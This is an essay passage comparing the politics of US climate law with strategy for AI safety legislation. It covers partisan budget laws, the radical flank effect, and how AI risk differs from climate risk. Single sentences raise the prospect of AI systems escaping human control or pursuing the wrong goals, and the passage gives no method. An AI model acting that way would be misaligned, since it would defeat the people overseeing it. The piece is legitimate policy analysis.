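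In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act without a single Republican vote in either chamber, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate. Estimates of its climate spending ran from hundreds of billions of dollars to a trillion or more, according to Second Thoughts, which called it the reward for decades of patient work. In 2025 Vice President JD Vance broke another 50–50 Senate tie to pass a Republican budget law that ended the tax credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power.

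Supporters of party ownership can point out that the bipartisan route had already failed in 2003, when the Senate voted 55 to 43 against a climate bill by the Republican John McCain and the Democrat Joe Lieberman. If Democrats had waited for Republican support, the country would probably never have had a climate law on this scale. Credits for batteries, nuclear and geothermal power also survived the repeal, as did the plants that companies had already built.

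Opponents can point out that little protected the rest of the law's energy credits. Much of the investment had gone to Republican districts, which was supposed to give Republicans a reason to keep the law. In early 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their leaders to preserve the credits, but nearly all of them put party loyalty ahead of local jobs and voted for the final bill.

A month after passing the 2022 law, the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve a treaty amendment phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. American manufacturers supported the amendment, and few voters had heard of it. Some AI safety advocates would like to pass laws this way, by keeping AI out of the news and negotiating quietly. That was already difficult by November 2026, after data centers had become a campaign issue.

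AI safety advocates can't easily copy the strategy behind the 2022 climate law. Democrats passed it through a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate but is limited mainly to taxes and spending. One party can put AI safety on the agenda, but rules on testing or licensing AI would normally need 60 Senate votes, which usually means winning some from the other party. This is why Leicht wants advocates who can explain AI safety to each party in its own terms.

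Neither party had clearly claimed AI as its issue before the midterms. Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) reported in February that a growing number of Democrats were campaigning on AI regulation, but six months later Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) said the party still had no vision for AI. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* proposes raising awareness before the next presidential race, because a concerned president could slow AI development. Advocates could do this in both parties' primaries.

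Polarization made American climate policy less stable, but the history doesn't show that advocates should always avoid it. A weaker bipartisan law is better than a stronger partisan one only if it can pass and would do enough. A short-lived law might also be more useful for AI than for climate. Emissions cuts have to continue for decades, whereas three years of mandatory testing could matter a great deal if companies built the first systems capable of escaping human control during those years.

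### Do extreme voices help moderates?

MIRI thinks it helps to have its demands in public debate even if they aren't popular. This might work partly because a call to shut everything down could make a call for audits sound modest.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested this idea, known as the radical flank effect, in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about the animal rights movement and the other about the climate movement. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, whose tactics and goals varied. When the second group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, participants thought the moderate group was less radical, identified with it more and supported it more, although its description hadn't changed. Radical goals did not produce the effect.

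MIRI's demands are radical but its tactics are books, briefings and a planned march, so these results give little support to the hope that its demands will help moderates. The results apply more directly to violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that people in AI safety condemned an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, while some other critics of AI celebrated it. It suggests that such an attack was foreseeable, because the movement had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action.

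Apart from the harm to their victims, such attacks cannot be expected to help moderates. Participants in the experiments read separate descriptions of the two groups, but someone who sees an attack on the news may not know that AI safety has factions. Opponents also have a strong incentive to blame all of them. People can also like a moderate group more without becoming more willing to support the law it wants.

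### Where the analogy could break

Climate policy has taken decades, and AI policy may not have that long. In 2023 Second Thoughts wrote that the really serious risks would come in the middle and long run. In 2026 Chan and colleagues warned that AI could automate most AI research within a few years. A shorter schedule weakens the advice to plan for the long term and makes it riskier to spend years building new institutions. It strengthens Heninger's advice to find allies in both parties early, because there may be no time to repair a partisan split.

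For much of the climate movement's history, few people in the fossil fuel industry acknowledged the problem, whereas leading AI executives have signed warnings that AI poses a risk of extinction. Those warnings would make it hard for AI companies to run a united campaign of denial, so advocates may learn less from the fight against climate denial than they expect. The lesson about trusted messengers becomes more important, since many people distrust the companies giving the warnings.

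Advocates disagree about how intuitive the threat is. Some say people easily grasp why a smarter species would be dangerous, whereas the danger of a colorless gas that slowly warms the planet has to be explained. Polls partly support them, since most Americans are at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Yet messages about extinction came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking. Perhaps people can easily imagine a machine takeover but find it hard to believe. If so, AI communicators need fewer explanations than climate scientists did and more examples of real incidents, which supports the campaigner's advice to be concrete.

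The costs of action also fall on different people. Climate policy affects anyone who drives a car or heats a home, but only a handful of companies and perhaps one or two dozen countries matter for the most advanced AI. Second Thoughts predicts that safety measures will cost very little compared with rebuilding the energy system. The lesson from Britain and Australia, that opponents can turn voters against a policy by blaming it for their bills, therefore applies less to AI. But a slowdown could delay the benefits people hope for from AI, and *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. If many jobs and pensions come to depend on AI companies, voters will feel the cost of restraint more directly, and the lesson will apply again.

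Second Thoughts recommends celebrating early victories, but AI safety campaigners will struggle to do so because AI risk has no agreed measure comparable to temperature for climate change, and successful safety work may have no visible result. Climate history supports the lesson about not relying on a crisis. The party gap on climate grew even though Americans could see the effects of fires and floods, so campaigners can't count on a visible AI accident to unite the parties.

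Climate policy now largely means building things, while much of AI safety means slowing or stopping them. Permit requirements and lawsuits hinder climate policy when they delay wind farms, but they could help AI safety advocates delay data centers. Solar power became cheaper than coal and attracted buyers who don't care about the climate, but Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI. The advice to offer a hopeful vision applies less well to AI safety, because slowing or stopping AI gives people less to look forward to.

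Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, is more optimistic about technical solutions. She quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who says that about 40 measures, none of which seems that hard, would probably remove much of the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. She concludes that AI safety, like climate, mainly lacks political will. Even easy measures take time and money, though, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to skip them. That strengthens the case for requiring them by law, and for passing those laws with support from both parties. If Congress repealed such a law, a company could drop the required safety tests that day, whereas a solar farm can keep running after its subsidy ends.
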